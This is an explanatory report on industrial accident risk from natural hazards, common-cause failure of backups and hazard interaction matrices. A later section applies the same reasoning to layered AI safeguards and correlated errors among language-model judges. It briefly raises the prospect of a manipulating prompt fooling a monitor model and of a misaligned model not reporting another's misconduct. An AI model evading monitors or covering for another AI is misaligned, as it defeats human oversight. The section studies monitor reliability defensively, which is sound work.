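Sorichetti, Misuri and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-risk Approach to the QRA of Natech Scenarios*, calculated this risk for propane vessels in an invented plant. Their model predicted that a 200-year flood would certainly break the vessels, so the release frequency is the same as the flood's, 0.005 a year. By their figures, about 2.5% of releases lead to a jet fire, 1.7% to a flash fire (a brief fire in a cloud of gas) and 3.9% to an explosion. In the other 92% or so, the propane disperses without burning.

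Natural hazards change the event tree. If lightning started the accident, Necci and Krausmann set the probability of ignition to 1. A dike normally stops a spill from spreading, but in a major flood it is already full of water, so the analyst should count it as absent. Anything that had to fail for the release to happen must also count as failed in every later branch. For example, if a power cut caused the release, an electric pump cannot supply water to fight the fire.

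The last step uses ordinary models of heat, blast and toxic gas to estimate the probability of death at each point around the plant. These models need few changes apart from their inputs for weather and ground conditions. The number of people in range is harder to estimate. People may have left after a flood warning, while an earthquake may have trapped them or destroyed the buildings where they would have sheltered.

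### Why n units give 2ⁿ − 1 combinations

A conventional study can usually consider one leak at a time, because two unrelated leaks on the same day are very unlikely. But a flood can break several tanks within an hour. Each tank is either damaged or not, so n tanks have 2ⁿ possible combinations, or 2ⁿ − 1 excluding the one in which no tank is damaged.

Suppose a flood comes 0.01 times a year to a site with three tanks, and damages tank A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.1. The seven combinations are:

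| Damaged tanks | Calculation | Probability in a flood | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.0036 |
| B only | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| C only | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| A and B | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| A and C | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| B and C | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| A, B and C | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

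The flood leaves all three tanks intact with the remaining probability of 0.36. It damages more than one tank in 15% of cases.

In general, if S is the set of damaged units, its frequency is the frequency of the flood, times Ψ for every unit in S, times 1 − Ψ for every unit outside it:

f(S) = f × ∏ Ψᵢ (for i in S) × ∏ (1 − Ψᵢ) (for i not in S)

If N(S) is the expected number of deaths from that combination, the total for one flood is the sum over all the combinations:

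Expected deaths per year = Σ f(S) × N(S)

The analyst repeats this for each reference flood and adds the results to the figure for ordinary accidents.

The multiplication in f(S) is correct only if the tanks fail independently of one another, given the flood. Antonioni and colleagues call this their main assumption. It allows for the flood as a shared cause, since every tank faces the same water, but it leaves out cases where a floating tank rams its neighbour or the operator has let the levels in all the tanks run low at the same time. In such cases, the chance of losing several tanks at once is higher than the formula gives.

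N(S) involves a similar simplification. To estimate the chance that a person at a given spot dies, Antonioni and colleagues add the chances from the separate accidents and cap the total at 1. But a person injured in the first fire may be more likely to die in the second, which would make the harm superadditive. Necci and Krausmann acknowledge this problem but say that the data to model it are scarce or missing.

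### A flood at a plant with 32 vessels

Antonioni and colleagues tried their method on a site based on a real industrial layout, with 23 pressurised vessels and nine ordinary tanks. These 32 units can be damaged in 2³² − 1 combinations, or about 4.3 billion. They dropped every combination expected less than once in 10 billion years. For the worst flood, this left about 30,000 combinations, of which 11,000 contributed significantly to the risk. Such a cut-off is unavoidable, but Necci and Krausmann warn against carelessly dropping rare combinations that would be catastrophic.

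The study compared four floods:

| Return period | Depth | Speed | Chlorine vessel fails | Propane vessel fails | Petrol tank fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 2.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 33% | 100% | 19% |
| 500 years | 0.5 m | 2.0 m/s | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 200 years | 1.15 m | 0.75 m/s | 0% | 3% | 8% |
| 30 years | 0.75 m | 0.5 m/s | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Including floods in the calculation raised the plant's expected death toll from 0.00884 to 14.8 a year, an almost 1,700-fold increase, mainly because floods are very common compared with industrial accidents. The conventional frequency of a major release from one chlorine vessel is 0.0000005 a year. The 2-metre flood alone causes such a release 0.00066 times a year, more than a thousand times as often.

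The figure of 14.8 deaths a year is hard to take literally. Only chlorine could reach the residents in harmful amounts, and only the 2-metre flood broke the chlorine vessels. The site has 100 workers, so that one flood must account for nearly all the deaths, or roughly 7,000 each time it happens. The calculation assumed that nobody had evacuated. This may be realistic if a levee bursts, but on a long river there would be hours or days of warning.

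The comparison between pieces of equipment is probably the more useful result. The horizontal vessels stood on concrete bases 25 centimetres high, and none failed in the half-metre flash flood. The model would have given them a high probability of failure if they had not been on bases.

The same arithmetic lets an operator compare hazards. Sorichetti and colleagues applied it to four vessels exposed to earthquakes, floods and lightning. The three hazards together raised expected deaths to about 410 times the conventional figure. Lightning accounted for 54% of the increase, floods for 41% and earthquakes for 6%. When the researchers gave extra weight to accidents with many victims, floods moved ahead of lightning, 53% to 41%. An operator with money for only one improvement would therefore have to decide how much worse one large accident is than many small ones. The study adds up the hazards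 one by one, so it does not cover chains in which one natural hazard triggers another.

### When the flood also disables the barrier

The calculation so far covers the damage a natural event does to tanks. The same event can also disable the safety barriers, as at Kocaeli, and this is the greater difference from ordinary industrial risk. In an ordinary leak, the barriers are usually in their normal state because the cause of the leak didn't affect them.

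In an invented example, a tank has an ordinary release 0.001 times a year, and the barrier that should control the release fails with probability 0.01. A flood occurs 0.01 times a year, damages the tank with probability 0.05, and disables the barrier with probability 0.5.

| | Ordinary route | Flood route |
|---|---|---|
| Releases per year | 0.001 | 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 |
| Probability that the barrier fails | 0.01 | 0.5 |
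| Uncontrolled releases per year | 0.00001 | 0.00025 |

The flood causes half as many releases as ordinary faults, but 25 times as many uncontrolled releases. An analyst who used the ordinary 1% for both routes would get 0.000005 for the flood and conclude that it was the smaller risk.

The mistake would also lead the operator to spend money on the wrong improvement. A barrier ten times as reliable in ordinary conditions would prevent 0.000009 uncontrolled releases a year. Raising the existing barrier above the water, so that it failed in 5% of floods instead of 50%, would prevent 0.000225, again 25 times as many.

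The 0.5 in this example has to be the chance that the barrier fails in floods that damage the tank, not the average over all floods. Suppose half of the floods are shallow and half are deep. Shallow floods never damage the tank, but they disable the barrier 20% of the time. Deep floods damage the tank 10% of the time and disable the barrier 80% of the time. The averages are still 0.05 and 0.5, but the only floods that damage the tank are now the ones most likely to disable the barrier. The frequency of uncontrolled releases is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.0004 a year instead of 0.00025.

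### How often barriers fail in floods and earthquakes

Few measurements exist from which to estimate a number like 0.5, so Misuri, Landucci and Cozzani surveyed experts for *Assessment of safety barrier performance in Natech scenarios*. They sent an online survey about 16 barriers to academics, consultants, plant staff and regulators. Forty-one people answered, and the researchers used the answers of the 38 with relevant experience. For each barrier, the experts rated how likely it was to be unavailable right after a flood and right after an earthquake, choosing from seven phrases between "impossible" and "certain". The researchers converted the phrases into numbers from 0 to 1 and used the median answer as the barrier's modification factor, φ.

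Active barriers, such as sprinklers, have to switch on when needed. For these the researchers adjust the probability of failure on demand (PFD), starting from its ordinary value, PFD₀:

PFD = φ + (1 − φ) × PFD₀

The natural event disables the barrier with probability φ, and if it doesn't, the barrier may still fail for ordinary reasons. If a sprinkler system normally fails 1% of the time and φ is 0.75 for earthquakes, its probability of failure in an earthquake is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.01, or about 75%. Passive barriers, such as walls and dikes, have nothing to switch on, so the researchers multiply their normal effectiveness by 1 − φ.

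Some of the median factors were:

| Barrier | Type | Flood | Earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dikes and catch basins | Passive | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Sprinklers and water curtains | Active | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Inert-gas system that keeps air out of tanks | Active | about 0.5 | 0.625 |

On average, the experts expected earthquakes to disable more barriers than floods would, and active barriers to be affected more than passive ones. Dikes were the clear exception, since floodwater can cover them.

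These numbers are rough, partly because the experts disagreed widely about some barriers. For sprinklers in a flood, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.175 to 0.75. The scale also counted "uncertain" as 0.25, so an expert who ticked it to mean "I don't know" in effect rated the barrier as fairly sturdy. The survey left out emergency crews and procedures because they vary too much from site to site.

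The most serious limitation is that the researchers told the experts to ignore the intensity of the event. They wanted results that applied generally, and they present the factors as generic starting values that need adjusting for each site. *A framework of sensitivity analysis for the performance assessment of safety barriers* criticises such studies for the same reason, noting that analysts typically rely on expert judgement without considering the magnitude of the hazard. As the shallow and deep floods above show, ignoring intensity can bias the result as well as make it less precise, and the bias would usually make the plant look safer than it is.

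A later paper, *Assessment of risk modification due to safety barrier performance degradation* (Misuri, Landucci and Cozzani, 2021), sets out three levels of detail. The analyst makes a quick estimate for simple barriers, uses the factors from the survey for standard systems, and draws a fault tree for complex ones. A fault tree is a diagram that works backwards from the failure of the whole system to the component faults that could cause it. The results go into an event tree that covers escalation, such as a fire spreading from one tank to the next because the sprinklers between them have failed. In a test case in *The role of safety barrier performance depletion* (Misuri, Landucci and Cozzani, 2022), the calculated overall risk was markedly higher with the updated barrier figures.

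Analysts with less time can use a shortcut from the European guide, which takes the lower of a barrier's ordinary reliability and its chance of surviving the natural event. A flare system that normally works 99% of the time and has a 10% chance of being damaged by a storm gets a reliability of 90%, close to the 89.1% given by the formula for active barriers. When nobody knows whether a system would survive, Necci and Krausmann advise counting it as failed unless it was designed to withstand an event at least that strong.

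### RAPID-N and PANR

A full study takes data and staff that many operators and towns don't have. RAPID-N, a free web tool from the Joint Research Centre, estimates and maps Natech risk more quickly. *Multi-hazard risk assessment in process industries* (He, Chen and Weng, 2021) classes it as semi-quantitative. The tool sorts damage into broad classes called damage states, such as "minor" or "major", and uses fragility curves to get the probability of each. It then links each damage state to one kind of release. In Necci and Krausmann's example, minor damage means a 10-millimetre hole, moderate damage a 50-millimetre hole, major damage the loss of all the contents in ten minutes, and catastrophic damage their immediate loss.

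The link between damage and release is a convention rather than a measured relationship. A more accurate method would give each damage state a probability for every size of release. According to the guide, nobody had used that method, partly because the necessary statistics did not exist.

PANR, short for Preliminary Assessment of Natech Risk, needs even less. Ana Maria Cruz and Norio Okada designed it for cities, where the neighbours of a plant matter as much as the plant. For each tank of hazardous material, the user gives four scores from 1 to 5:

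- the likelihood of a release in a given natural disaster
- the potential for the release to set off accidents at other tanks
- the consequences for the people nearby
- the consequences for essential facilities in the affected area

The index is the likelihood score multiplied by the sum of the other three scores, and it ranges from 3 to 75. A town can use it to see which tanks need attention first, and can score them again after an improvement. The index does not measure deaths or financial losses, so a tank with a score of 60 isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one with a score of 30.

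### The legal duty and the missing data

The EU's Seveso III Directive requires operators of "upper-tier" sites, which hold the largest quantities of dangerous substances, to provide safety reports that include an assessment of natural hazards. The reports must give the causes and probability of possible major accidents. In judging what is acceptable, some member states set limits on the risk to an individual, while others set limits on consequences such as heat or blast pressure, however unlikely the accident.

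The directive required operators to assess Natech risk when they had little guidance on how to do it. A 2012 study by Krausmann and Baranzini found that a general lack of guidance was holding back Natech assessment in the EU. Guides to particular hazards followed. Ten years after the directive, Necci and Krausmann published what they describe as the first comprehensive technical guide for operators that covers all natural hazards. They advise operators not to rely on past records alone, since climate change is altering the frequency and strength of floods and storms. Germany's technical rules account for this by adding a margin to the expected severity.

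The most important gap is in fragility data, and guidance cannot make up for it. Necci and Krausmann found systematic vulnerability studies only for the most common equipment, above all storage tanks. They found almost no quantitative work on the pumps, power supplies, instruments and safety systems whose failure turns a leak into a disaster. Analysts have to rely on expert judgement instead, which makes the results more uncertain than those of a conventional study.

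Research has also concentrated on a few hazards. He and colleagues report that earthquakes, floods and lightning account for 54% of the publications on quantitative Natech assessment. Lightning deserves the attention, but the 2012 study found that low temperatures had also caused significantly more accidents in the EU than earthquakes or windstorms. Small events have been neglected too. People usually think of Natech accidents as rare catastrophes, but Di Talia, Antonioni and Cozzani, in *A Novel Index-Based Method for the Risk Assessment of Low-Intensity Natech Events*, point out that receding floodwater has caused several cases of pollution in the last decade. They propose an index for these smaller events.

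He and colleagues add that assessments usually neglect how the natural hazard and the accident affect each other while both are happening. For example, wind can feed a fire, and floodwater can carry a toxic spill into a town. An analyst who leaves out these effects may underestimate the harm from each combination, even after adding up all 2ⁿ − 1 of them correctly.

Where there is too little data to estimate a probability, Necci and Krausmann suggest ranking the accidents in words, from "very likely" to "rare". An operator can use this ranking to decide which accidents to deal with first, but it cannot show that one route to an accident is 25 times as frequent as another.

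## Why do backup systems fail together?

Engineers install a backup because two machines are less likely to fail together than one is to fail alone. How much less likely depends on whether they fail for separate reasons. If a single event can stop both, which is called a common-cause failure, the backup gives much less protection than its own reliability suggests.

### The beta-factor model

Suppose a plant has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 attempts (0.01 × 0.01). But the generators probably share a fuel supplier, a maintenance crew and a design, so one bad fuel delivery could stop both.

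The beta-factor model allows for this by dividing each generator's failures into two groups. A fraction β come from shared causes and strike all the copies at once. The rest strike one copy at a time. If Q is the probability that a given generator fails, then:

P(both fail) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081. The probability that both generators fail is about 0.00108, roughly eleven times what it would be if they failed independently. Because nearly all of this comes from the first term, which represents shared causes, adding a third identical generator would lower the probability of losing them all only to about 0.00100. Halving the shared causes, for example by testing the fuel, would reduce it far more.

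The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every copy. US nuclear analysts mostly use a refinement called the alpha-factor model, which estimates the fraction of failure events that disable exactly two copies, exactly three, and so on. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1.1% of failure events in motor-driven pumps disable two pumps together, compared with 3.5% of those with an environmental cause, such as debris or abnormal heat. For some equipment, the environmental factor is up to 16 times the general one.

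### Why β misses the flood

If both generators are in a basement that floods, the probability that both fail is close to 1. No value of β can reproduce this, because β only sets the fraction of ordinary failures that the generators share, while the flood raises Q, the probability that each generator fails. Even β = 1 gives a joint failure probability of only 0.01.

Suppose the plant loses grid power from ordinary causes 0.1 times a year, and a flood that cuts grid power and disables both generators occurs 0.001 times a year. With a 0.0011 chance that both generators fail during an ordinary power cut, ordinary cuts cause 0.1 × 0.0011, or 0.00011, blackouts a year. The flood causes 0.001 blackouts a year, so it accounts for about 1% of the power cuts but 90% of the blackouts. An analyst who applied the 0.0011 chance to the flood as well would estimate only about 0.000001 flood-related blackouts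 a year and ignore the flood.

Routine records are unlikely to reveal that backup systems can fail together. If staff test each of the two generators every month for 40 years, they record 960 starts, perhaps none during a flood. Even ordinary common-cause failures are now so rare that their probability is hard to estimate. Ma and colleagues counted about 33 such events a year in the US database for 1997–2001, but only about three a year for 2017–2020.

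According to the IAEA, common-cause events in a plant model stand for dependencies the model doesn't represent explicitly. An analyst who knows about the flood should therefore take it out of β and give it its own branch in the event tree. On that branch, each backup gets a probability of failing in the flood, as safety barriers do in the Natech calculation. β then covers only the shared causes that nobody has listed.

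### The Arkema plant in Crosby, Texas

In August 2017, Hurricane Harvey flooded Arkema's chemical plant near Houston. The plant made organic peroxides, unstable chemicals used to make plastics. Peroxides constantly break down and give off heat. Above a certain temperature, they produce heat faster than they lose it and eventually catch fire. Arkema kept the most sensitive ones in seven refrigerated warehouses.

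According to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) report on the accident, *Organic Peroxide Decomposition, Release, and Fire at Arkema Crosby Following Hurricane Harvey* (2018), a company team had analysed the hazards of the warehouses in 2013. The team judged that a power cut would be an intolerable risk without safeguards, and gave the existing backups four "credits" for reducing it. A credit in this kind of analysis usually stands for a tenfold reduction in risk, so four credits imply that all the backups would fail together in about one power cut in 10,000.

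| Backup | Credits | Effect of the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency generators | 2 | They started, but the rising water forced workers to switch them off. |
| Liquid nitrogen, piped in to cool the warehouses | 1 | Water covered the pipes. |
| Moving the peroxides to another cold building or a refrigerated trailer | 1 | Every warehouse lost power, forklifts and trucks broke down, and water got into the fuel tanks of three trailers. |

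The plant's backups were diverse: the nitrogen system needed no electricity, and the trailers ran on their own diesel and could stay cold for over a week. This diversity would have protected the plant well against a grid fault, but all the backups stood on the same low ground and could flood together.

Water reached the main transformers at about 2 am on 28 August. By the end of that day, workers in chest-high water had carried the last 2,160 containers into the ninth trailer. The crew left the next day by rescue boat or other emergency transport. Three of the nine trailers were stuck in the flood. One of them burned on 31 August and the other two on 1 September. The six trailers on higher ground probably still had refrigeration, but nobody could safely check, so officials deliberately burned them. In all, about 160 tonnes of peroxides burned.

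The hurricane also made the fire more harmful. Officials had evacuated everyone within 2.4 km of the plant, but they kept a highway through the zone open because flooding had closed parts of the main route for relief supplies. Twenty-one people, including police officers who had driven through the smoke, sought medical help after exposure to the fumes.

Under Arkema's own manual, a safeguard earned no credit if the event that started the accident could also disable it, and floods were listed among such events. The 2013 team applied the manual's method to a power cut, a compressor failure and a refrigerant leak. Its report doesn't mention flooding, which company policy did not require teams to consider until 2014. Long-serving employees remembered no more than 60 centimetres of water on the site, but Harvey brought over 1.5 metres to some parts of it.

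Few people could have predicted how high the water would rise at Arkema's site, but anyone who compared the heights of the generators, pipes and fuel tanks could have seen that one deep flood would disable them all. A flood map had placed the whole site in a floodplain since 2007, and Arkema's insurer had pointed out the risk in 2016. The Texas Tribune (2018) quoted Arkema's response that the CSB had accurately described the "unforeseeable nature of the situation". Arkema was partly right, because the water rose more than 60 centimetres above the level of a 500-year flood. The CSB concluded that the backups, apart from the nitrogen, would probably have coped with a 100-year flood. It recommended that Arkema ensure that critical safeguards such as backup power work during hurricanes and floods.

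### What nuclear regulators changed after 2011

After Fukushima, regulators required nuclear plants to prepare for the loss of their installed equipment, whatever the cause. In March 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered each plant to plan for losing all AC power and normal access to cooling water at every reactor on its site at once. Operators first use whatever installed equipment still works, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps. They then connect portable pumps and generators stored on site, and finally bring in more from elsewhere. The industry opened two depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, to deliver equipment within 24 hours. It also standardised the connectors, after mismatched sockets had made a backup line useless at Fukushima Daiichi.

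Japan's new rules, in force since July 2013, require nuclear plants to diversify their power sources, with both fixed and mobile alternatives to their emergency diesel generators and batteries that last 24 hours. For the "stress tests" European regulators ran in 2011 and 2012, operators examined earthquakes and floods beyond the design limits together with the loss of power and cooling. In 2014 the association of western European nuclear regulators added combinations of natural hazards to its common safety requirements.

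Before 2011, risk assessments mostly considered one reactor at a time. The IAEA's 2016 revised design standard requires designers to consider hazards that affect several or all reactors on a site, and to give each reactor its own safety systems. There is still little data for assessing several reactors together. Ma and colleagues note that the NRC's database collects common-cause failures within single reactor units, and that a limited study of failures across units is only planned.

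Portable equipment can also fail from the same cause as the equipment it replaces, for example if it is stored where the same flood can reach it. NRC staff had proposed requiring plants to protect this equipment against the floods and earthquakes described in updated hazard estimates. In 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to drop this as a general requirement and left the updated hazards to case-by-case review. Some sites may therefore protect their portable equipment using the same old flood estimate as the rest of the plant.

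### Do AI safeguards share causes of failure?

AI developers also use layers of protection. A company may train a model to refuse harmful requests, use a second model to screen its answers, and use a third to watch for suspicious behaviour. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that the value of such layers depends on how correlated their failures are. If ten safety techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and fail independently, all ten fail with probability 0.0000000001. If they always fail together, that probability is 0.1, the same as for a single technique.

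The beta-factor model shows that even a small share of common-cause failures can make backups much more likely to fail together. In this model, β is the fraction of each layer's failures that come from a cause shared by all the layers. If ten layers each fail independently with probability 0.1, the probability that all ten fail is 10⁻¹⁰. With β = 0.1, that probability is about 0.01, or 100 million times as high.

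Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for aligning AI systems against seven conditions that might make them fail. These conditions include developers being unwilling to pay for safety and a sudden jump in capabilities. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though with notable variation. Their analysis is theoretical and provides no value that could serve as β. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) observes that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between events altogether.

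### Measured errors in language models

Researchers have measured one kind of dependence directly by giving many language models (the systems behind chatbots) the same questions and checking whether they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests, plus models' ratings of how well the CV and job description matched in each of 1,800 pairs. For the tests, the study counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

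| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Comparing models' shared errors with random guessing is a weak test, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Comparing different pairs of models is more informative. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. The best models, which a developer would most like to use as checkers, may therefore be the least independent.

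Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether a panel of models is more reliable than one. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

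Kohli converts the average correlation between the models' errors, φ, into a number of independent votes:

Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 models and a correlation of φ = 0.391, the panel is worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding similar models cannot raise that above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Some of this correlation may not be error in the usual sense, because the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people, and a third of the items were those on which people disagreed most. But the panel was also worth about two votes in a separate test in which models chose the better of two responses.

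Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in 400 pairs. The three were right 91% to 93% of the time, with an average error correlation of 0.56, and made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five smaller open-weight models were right 66% of the time but had an error correlation of 0.20. Adjusting for question difficulty left the overlap among the leading models almost unchanged, so hard questions alone don't explain it.

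Similar results have come from quite different tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and another kind of AI judge. Possible reasons included similar training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters, but the data were not enough to tell these apart.

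### When one model checks another

A checker is useful only if it is right when the first model is wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that both are wrong, where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

For two models with the same error rate, ρ measures almost the same thing as β. The two generators with β = 0.1 have a correlation of 0.099. If two judges are each wrong in 8% of cases and their errors have Hossain and colleagues' correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in about 4.8% of cases. The second judge is therefore wrong in about 60% of the cases the first gets wrong.

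By the same formula, two of the smaller models would both be wrong about 16% of the time, despite their lower correlation. Gorbett and colleagues also found that accuracy can matter more than independence when they tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims. They used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A developer may therefore gain very little by buying the checker from a different company.

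Shared errors also distort the scores models give one another. Kim and colleagues used each company's most accurate model as a judge and found that these judges overrated weaker models, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake.

Researchers can detect some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses shared errors when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

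These experiments measure mistakes on fixed questions, mostly in ordinary conditions, so they are more like a backup generator's monthly test than its use in a flood. They don't measure how often a prompt that manipulates a model would also fool the model monitoring it, or whether a misaligned model would report another's misconduct. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output than when both judge the same fixed claim. Human reviewers and access controls might fail for other reasons, so the correlation between models can't be used to estimate their failures.

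Hossain and colleagues simulated one concentrated failure. Some of their judges tended to favour a response because of its position in the prompt. The researchers reversed the answer key on pairs where these judges had strongly backed the response that the reversed key marked as wrong, so the majority was nearly always wrong on those pairs. As the share of reversed pairs rose from 5% to 20%, the accuracy of the decisions with the strongest majorities fell from 90% to 79%. The measured correlation also fell, from 0.22 before any reversals to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent as it became less reliable. This failure was artificial, but a milder version appeared in the unaltered data, where removing one cluster of similar judges corrected the majority in 104 of 319 wrong decisions.

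## What does a hazard interaction matrix show?

An interaction matrix is a table with the same events as rows and columns, where each cell records how the row event affects the column event. To fill one in, an analyst has to consider every pair of events, including pairs nobody had thought to combine. Arkema's safety team studied power cuts at its Texas plant but never asked what else a flood would do there. Filling in a matrix with a row for floods would have required them to ask. If the analyst can also put probabilities in the cells, they can calculate how often a chain of events will end in a particular failure.

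### How Gill and Malamud filled in their matrix

Gill and Malamud (2014), in *Reviewing and visualizing the interactions of natural hazards*, drew up a matrix of 21 natural hazards, from earthquakes and floods to wildfires and asteroid impacts. The rows list the hazard that comes first and the columns list the hazard that follows, which gives 441 cells. The cells on the diagonal are for hazards that can set off more of their own kind, as an earthquake sets off aftershocks. Gill and Malamud searched scientific papers and less formal reports and found evidence of an interaction in 90 cells, about a fifth.

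A diagonal line splits each cell in two. The upper triangle is shaded if the row hazard can trigger the column hazard, and the lower one is shaded if the row hazard can make the column hazard more likely. The 90 shaded cells contain 78 triggering relations and 75 of increased probability, so 63 cells must contain both, 15 only triggering, and 12 only increased probability. The depth of the shading shows whether the row hazard can bring on one or a few events or many, as when a storm sets off thousands of landslides.

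A shaded cell means only that the interaction can happen somewhere. Some of the interactions are indirect. In a footnote, Gill and Malamud explain that a long cold period can build up glaciers, which lowers sea levels and so reduces the pressure that keeps some volcanoes from erupting. Scientists still disagree about other interactions, including the effect of earthquakes on volcanoes.

Gill and Malamud graded the links to separate common ones from rare ones. They sorted the 90 interactions into three levels by how well scientists can describe the secondary hazard once they know about the primary one. For the triggering pairs, they used a nine-point scale to rate how much the two hazards overlap in space and how likely the second is to follow in time. A storm that triggers a landslide rates high on both, while a landslide that triggers a volcanic eruption rates low on both. They also sorted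 the interactions into five categories by how the intensity of the secondary hazard relates to that of the primary one. None of these grades is a probability, and Gill and Malamud stress that the likelihood of any link depends on local geology, water and human activity.

Amplification and impedance don't fit into the matrix's cells because they involve three events. For example, covering the ground as a city grows makes it easier for a storm to cause a flood. A cell could pair the flood with either the storm or the city's growth, but not both. Gill and Malamud instead draw such cases as flow diagrams in which some arrows point at other arrows. The likelihood of amplification depends on whether the first hazard occurs, whether it triggers the second, and whether the amplifying condition affects that link.

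Human activity also starts chains of hazards. Gill and Malamud (2017), in *Hazard Interrelationship Matrix (Anthropogenic Processes)*, added 18 kinds of deliberate but non-malicious activity and described how they trigger or influence the same 21 natural hazards.

### Telling a trigger from a rise in probability

The split cells are useful only if analysts can tell the two relations apart. Besides checking whether a threshold is crossed, Gill and Malamud suggest asking whether the sequence of events is direct. Sinking ground, for example, does not cause a flood by itself, but it makes one more likely the next time a river overflows. That sequence is indirect, so it counts as increased probability.

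A few days after an earthquake, a planner can count the landslides it triggered, while the slopes still standing are now more likely to fail. Before the earthquake, both effects are only possibilities, so people can know only afterwards whether an event was a trigger.

The magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Nepal in April 2015 triggered some landslides and made others more likely. The earthquake and its aftershocks triggered thousands of landslides across 30,000 square kilometres, at least 69 of which dammed rivers. The shaking also weakened slopes that held until the monsoon. When one of those slopes then gave way, rain triggered the landslide, but the earthquake had increased its probability. An analyst who looked only for triggers would have missed the earthquake's contribution. The matrix includes both causes, with the landslide in the upper triangle of the storm row and the lower triangle of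 the earthquake row.

### Five kinds of evidence in Guatemala

A civil-protection agency needs to know which of the interactions in the global matrix can happen in its own country. In *Construction of regional multi-hazard interaction frameworks, with an application to Guatemala*, Gill, Malamud and colleagues (2020) built what they believe is the first hazard interaction matrix for a whole country in the peer-reviewed literature. They started with the 441 cells of the global matrix, found that 19 of the 21 hazards were relevant to Guatemala, and went through the cells one by one. They identified 50 possible interactions, 30 of which involved both triggering and increased probability.

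They drew on five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What the researchers used | Interactions supported, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| International literature | 93 peer-reviewed and 76 other sources | 32 |
| Interviews | 21 hazard and civil-protection professionals | 28 |
| Workshop | 16 civil-protection professionals, for three hours | 13 |
| Civil-protection bulletins | 267 bulletins from June to October 2010 | 9 |
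| Field visits | Nine weeks in the southern highlands | – |

The literature was the best single source, but it did not cover 18 of the 50 interactions. On average, an interaction had support from only 1.6 of the four kinds of evidence for which there are counts. Some interactions came up only in interviews, such as floods on the Pacific coast that occur when a high tide coincides with a build-up of sediment in the rivers.

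The researchers searched the bulletins for six Spanish verbs, such as those for "provoke" and "generate", and got 143 hits. Only 39 of these described one natural hazard affecting another, and they yielded nine interactions. Officials issue bulletins when lives or property are in danger, so small or remote events rarely appear in them. Four months is also too short a period to estimate how often anything happens.

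The experts at the workshop disagreed widely. Each participant received a diagram of the 21 hazards and drew arrows for the triggering links they thought possible in Guatemala. One person drew 8 links and another drew 35, with a median of 15. Together they proposed 86 links, more than the 50 in the final matrix, yet the workshop supports only 13 of those 50. When the researchers classified the individual hazards, they counted workshop evidence only if at least half of the participants agreed, and they presumably applied a similar threshold to the interactions. Gill and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have confused triggering with increased probability, and that some could see their neighbours' drawings. Their agreement may therefore not have been fully independent.

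Narrower categories make the matrix more useful to someone deciding where to put a warning system. For the southern highlands, the researchers replaced "landslide" and similar broad terms with 33 specific types, such as rockfalls and lahars (mudflows of volcanic ash). They shaded 114 of the resulting 1,089 cells, or about 10%, which is nearly the same share as the 11% for the whole country.

Neither matrix gives the likelihood of an interaction. Some of the Guatemalan professionals had asked for it, and Gill and colleagues suggest that experts could estimate it once the matrix was complete.

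### Hours and decades

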